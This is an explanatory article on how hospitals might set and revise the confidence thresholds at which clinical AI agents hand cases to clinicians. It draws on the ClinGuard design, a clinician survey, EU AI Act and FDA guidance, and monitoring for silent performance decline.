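*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for hospital software that checks an AI agent's proposed actions before they are carried out. The design requires higher confidence for irreversible or urgent actions, such as changing a medicine, than for administrative drafts. High-risk orders stay as drafts until a clinician signs them. The team suggests a cautious starting confidence threshold of 0.9, which each hospital can adjust. So far, they have demonstrated the design only on old records.

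The FDA drew similar distinctions in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In one of its examples, described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

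### Perfect care, current care or no care

The share of escalated cases that end badly, q, should reflect what actually happens to those patients. Suppose a rural clinic's AI is wrong about 10% of patients with unclear eye photographs, and a specialist in the city would be wrong about 3%. A fifth of the patients with unclear photographs have the disease. If every escalated patient went to the specialist, escalation would clearly be worth it.

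If 40% never make the trip, q is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.8%, since a fifth of the patients who stay at home have a disease that nobody diagnoses. Escalation then prevents almost no harm, even before counting its cost to the clinic. The AI does about as well as the care these patients would get, although it looks dangerous compared with perfect care.

People can use the same argument to excuse bad software. If the clinic could pay for transport or a video appointment, the fair comparison would be with that option. A hospital that compares its AI with no care at all should first show that patients would otherwise get none.

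Current care is also hard to define because clinicians vary. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper suggests comparing the software with either an expert panel's consensus or a median practicing clinician when a question has no single correct answer. Software that matches the median clinician but not the panel might still help a patient whose own doctor is worse than the median.

### Reasons to keep review that prevents few errors

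In the worked example, reviews beyond the first 5,000 no longer reduce errors. A hospital might still want some of them for reasons the error count doesn't reflect.

The most serious problem is that the worst errors may be missing from the data. If 10,000 cases contain no disaster, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If one disaster is as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors, those 3 would do as much harm as 3,000 ordinary errors, far more than the 77 on the curve. An AI can also repeat one mistake in every hospital that uses it, while doctors' mistakes are more varied. But review helps only if the reviewer would recognise the disaster. For a common fault, checking a random sample of the AI's decisions would give early warning with far less reviewing.

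Review also gives the patient someone accountable for the decision. That accountability is worth little if the clinician has only seconds to approve each answer, because they take the blame for errors they couldn't prevent. Review can also have side benefits. One clinician surveyed for LaRocco, Tan and colleagues' *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) pointed out that doctors who no longer see refill requests lose track of which patients are due for a visit.

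Some patients want a person to decide. A hospital can respect that by letting any patient ask for a clinician, without having clinicians review the cases of patients who do not mind AI deciding. The number who would ask is uncertain. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on what patients want from AI is limited and comes from few parts of the world.

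Finally, clinicians who stop doing a task may become worse at it, and the hospital will need them to do it if the software fails. But approving the AI's answers may give them little practice at diagnosis. An hour spent diagnosing a smaller number of cases without the AI would probably preserve more skill.

### What else reviewers could do

The case against low-yield review is that clinicians could prevent more harm by spending the time elsewhere. At six minutes each, the first 1,000 reviews in the worked example take 100 hours and prevent a net 67 errors, or about one every 1.5 hours. The last 5,000 take 500 hours and correct 12 AI errors, which is about 42 hours per error prevented even if the reviewers introduce no errors of their own.

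Real figures can be higher. In the German screening study, radiologists found one cancer for roughly every 170 hours they spent on mammograms labelled normal. A programme with too few radiologists might prevent more harm by using those hours to shorten the wait for women with suspicious results.

This argument depends on how the hospital uses the hours it saves. Dropping the reviews could save lives if clinicians use that time to see patients who would otherwise wait for months, but if the hospital cuts staff and keeps the money, its patients lose a check and get nothing in return. Some clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey doubted that this was the right place to look for savings, and one called autonomous prescribing "a misguided use of resources". A hospital that drops reviews to free up time should therefore state how it will use that time and later check that it did so.

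None of the reasons for low-yield review requires a clinician to approve every case. Reviewing random samples, making clinicians available on request and having them practice regularly without AI would serve much of the same purpose in fewer hours. The exception is a disaster too rare for a sample to catch but harmful enough that preventing one would justify thousands of reviews.

### Who should set the threshold

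LaRocco and colleagues asked clinicians this question in an anonymous online survey, published in June 2026. The 136 respondents could all prescribe medicines in the US. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. They worked in many specialties, but most came from one university hospital system. 86% already used AI at work.

Survey respondents chose who should have the main say in how confident an AI agent must be to act without a clinician's review. No single option won a majority, but 59.5% chose one of the organisation-level bodies: a regulator (with or without adjustment by clinicians), an independent clinical board, or a mixed body that includes patients. Only 5.3% chose AI companies. The paper lists hospitals separately from the organisation-level bodies, so the remaining 35% includes people who chose hospitals, the reviewing clinician or something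 else.

Even if this sample had been random, the true figure behind the 59.5% could be between about 51% and 68%. The sample was not random, and the team thinks its results probably lean against AI. Still, the low support for AI companies is hard to attribute to sampling alone.

Two-thirds (67.4%) also said they would not permit AI to prescribe without calibrated escalation, meaning that the software hands over a case when its confidence is too low. The question had no option for people who oppose AI prescribing altogether, so this result doesn't show that they would permit it with escalation. Many probably oppose it altogether, since only 23.5% supported AI refills of low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off for patients with simple medical needs, and at most about 5% supported any new prescriptions.

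The respondents rated badly calibrated escalation as less safe than no escalation, perhaps because it creates false confidence. They also held organisations more responsible than individuals when a patient was harmed, even if a clinician had agreed with the AI. This is a reason to let organisations choose the escalation threshold, since whoever sets it controls how many errors go unreviewed.

Choosing how much to escalate involves both facts and value judgements. A hospital is best placed to measure its reviewers' error rate and the length of their queue, neither of which a national regulator can know. But the hospital also pays the reviewers, which gives it a reason to escalate too few cases. The company selling the AI has a similar conflict of interest if its product sells because it saves labour.

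Patients should judge how bad one outcome is compared with another, because they will live with the result. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues, who analysed nine Singaporean policy documents and ethical codes, warn that feedback after launch comes too late to change the balance of risk and benefit that developers built in. They ask whether patients should only advise, or also be able to trigger a review or delay a purchase.

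A public body that includes patients could reasonably set severity weights or a ceiling on serious misses. Each hospital would then calculate its own threshold from local data and publish it.

### What EU and US rules allow

As of 5 December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor US FDA policy sets an escalation rate for clinical AI. Neither rules out software that decides some cases alone.

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Under the official text (European Commission, *Article 14*), this oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias.

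The article does not require a person to approve each decision, except that two people must normally confirm a match when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data. An AI that clears low-risk mammograms on its own could therefore comply if staff can monitor it and step in. A hospital that has doctors approve everything could still fall short if they have no real means of judging the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that by focusing on companies that supply AI, the law does not adequately address over-reliance caused by the design of the system and the setting in which people use it.

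These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Devices already on the market by then will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. The technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, lists one as published and the rest as in development. Until 2028, the EU's medical device rules govern what a hospital may use, and Vara's certificate shows that they already allow an escalation rate below 100%.

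In the US, how much to escalate depends first on whether the software is a medical device. In January the FDA (2026) issued final guidance on software that advises clinicians. Such software can escape device regulation only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely primarily on that advice. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not address tools for patients.

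Software that makes a diagnosis alone fails that test, so it needs the FDA's authorisation for a specific use. The FDA has allowed such software for retinal screening since 2018, but LaRocco and colleagues report that the agency has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

Policy may follow the August discussion paper, which places each function on a grid (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). One axis runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. The FDA would expect more evidence for riskier functions. According to Innolitics, the agency would also count too much escalation as a failure, so software that sent everyone to the emergency department would score badly.

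The FDA's discussion paper changes no rules. Comments closed on 19 October, and in November Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds. Covington (2026), in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says formal policy could take months or years and notes that the discussion paper does not specify how much testing each part of the grid would need.

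### Revising the threshold

A threshold goes out of date when the AI, the patients or the reviewers change. But if the AI improves and stays well calibrated, the clinic can keep the same confidence threshold, and fewer cases will fall below it. A clinic that instead kept a fixed escalation rate would continue to review cases that no longer need review.

Performance can also decline slowly, without any single event that someone would report. Yang and colleagues call this silent failure and recommend continuous monitoring, with pre-agreed limits that trigger a response.

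Cases just above the threshold are the most useful to check. Suppose a clinic escalates every case below 95% confidence because review is worthwhile when the AI's chance of error exceeds 5%. It checks 150 cases with 95–96% confidence and finds 12 errors, or 8%. The true rate could be from about 4% to 14%, so the clinic should check more cases before it concludes that the threshold is too low. With 24 errors in 300 cases, the lower end of the range would be just above 5%, which would justify raising the threshold.

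Raising a threshold is usually safer than lowering it, provided reviewers have time for the extra cases. Wu and colleagues' design automatically reduces the software's autonomy when results get worse. If clinicians override too many escalations, staff test a new threshold in the background, where it affects no patients. The new threshold takes effect only after clinicians have reviewed the test results.

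Regulators have to decide which changes to clinical AI need new approval. The FDA already lets manufacturers agree on some changes with it in advance, but Yang and colleagues note that this works best for planned, limited changes. A hospital's software may rely on another company's language model, which that company can update at any time. In its paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates, and whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

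Reviewers need regular testing as well. If they lose skill because they see fewer cases, q rises and the formula lowers the threshold, so they see fewer still. A clinic that followed the formula mechanically could end up with software that none of its staff can check. Regularly giving clinicians cases to decide without the AI would slow the loss of skill and keep the estimate of q up to date.
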